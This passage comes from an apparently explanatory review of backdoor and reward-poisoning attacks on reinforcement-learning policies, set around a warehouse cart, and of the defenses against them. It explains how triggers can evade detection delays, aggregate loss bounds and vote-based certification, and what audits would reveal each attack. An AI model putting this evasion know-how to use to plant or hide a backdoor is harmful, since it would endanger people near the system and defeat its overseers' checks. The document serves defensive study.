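BehaviorGuard's method has weaknesses that these averages don't show. It replaces the policy's action with the one most common at the same time step in clean runs, whatever the current state. This may work in a game that always starts the same way, but the cart's most common action three seconds into one trip could drive it into a shelf on another. The method also waits for five high scores before it acts. On the cart, that takes half a second, which is enough for an attacker to show the trigger once at a dangerous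 moment.

The study also found that backdoored policies have slightly unusual action probabilities even without a trigger. A defender could use this to find a backdoor before anyone activates it. However, the study didn't vary the poisoning rate, so the difference might be smaller when the attacker alters fewer steps. It also didn't test attackers who try to avoid detection.

*Recover Triggered States* (2023) proposes replacing suspect observations rather than actions. A second network learns to predict the next state from earlier states and the policy's action, and the policy acts on the predicted clean state. This could remove natural triggers as well as patches, but the prediction could also leave out something real, such as a person who has just stepped in front of the cart.

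### Learning algorithms that tolerate corruption

Some learning algorithms limit the harm from corrupted rewards without identifying them. BARBAR-RL, for example, bounds the loss over $T$ episodes with total corruption $C$ at about $\sqrt T+C^2$. Suppose the cart makes 100,000 trips, each with a return between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, a total corruption of 100 gives a bound of about 0.1 per trip on the average loss. A total corruption of 1,000 gives a bound of about 10 per trip, which guarantees nothing because a trip can lose at most 1.

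Even a strong guarantee of this kind can hold for a policy with a backdoor, because it limits the total loss and not the loss in each state. If a policy always makes a mistake with value gap $g$ in a situation that occurs on a share $\mu$ of steps, it loses about $T\mu g$, where $T$ now counts steps. If the situation occurs on 0.001% of 10 million steps and the gap is 13, the loss is 1,300. The bound's $\sqrt T$ term allows a loss of about 3,200 even with no corruption, so the policy could drive into the shelf every time and still satisfy the bound.

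If the trigger never occurs in the honest task, $\mu$ is 0 and the backdoor adds no loss. Any bound on clean return is then compatible with a perfect backdoor, since the attacker also wants to keep clean return high. For the same reason, a task may be open to a backdoor even if replacing the learned policy takes many reward changes.

A guarantee about individual actions would be more useful. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies how many poisoned episodes a learner can tolerate in a recorded dataset. A simple way to get such a guarantee is to split the episodes into 50 groups, train a policy on each group and let the policies vote on every action. If braking gets 40 votes and driving forward gets 10, poisoning 14 episodes can change at most 14 votes, so braking still wins by at least 26 to 24.

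This protection weakens quickly if the attacker spreads the changes out. If the cart's 1,000 altered steps fall in 1,000 different trips, they could affect all 50 policies, even though they make up only 0.01% of the data. The defender also can't check the vote in a triggered state without knowing the trigger.

### Preventing the tampering

Kiourti and colleagues advise caution in using reinforcement learning for safety-critical systems unless training takes place in a controlled and secure environment, and they argue against outsourcing it. This advice follows from how the attacks work, but they didn't measure how much protection isolation gives. Isolation also wouldn't stop an engineer from installing a tampered component, such as TrojanentRL's rollout buffer.

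Checks on the training process would need to cover more than rewards. The table lists what three possible checks should reveal. These are predictions based on what each attack alters, not test results.

| Attack | Recompute rewards | Compare stored records with a separate log | Replay steps in a trusted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, from a tampered simulator | altered rewards | nothing | altered images and rewards |
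| SleeperNets | altered rewards | altered images and rewards | altered images and rewards |
| Q-Incept | some altered rewards | altered images, actions and rewards | altered images, actions and rewards |
| Daze | nothing | nothing | altered images and overridden actions |

Recomputing rewards would expose only some of Q-Incept's changes, because its penalty can equal the true reward, for example when both are 0. Replay is the most thorough of the three checks, but it requires an independent copy of the simulator and the same random numbers. A company that buys a proprietary simulator may have no other copy to compare it with.

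Reviewing the reward code would catch a line that rewards the cart for driving forward when it sees a red pallet next to a blue barrel. But this review would miss changes in the rollout buffer or the simulator, so engineers would also need to compare those files with trusted versions.

Testing a policy in rare states can reveal a natural trigger if the trigger appears in one of them. If the pallet and barrel appear together on 0.002% of steps, and steps are independent, random testing needs about 150,000 steps for a 95% chance of encountering them together at least once. The tester must then notice that driving forward was the wrong action. Arranging unusual combinations of objects would be faster, but neither approach is likely to produce an artificial patch that only the attacker knows.
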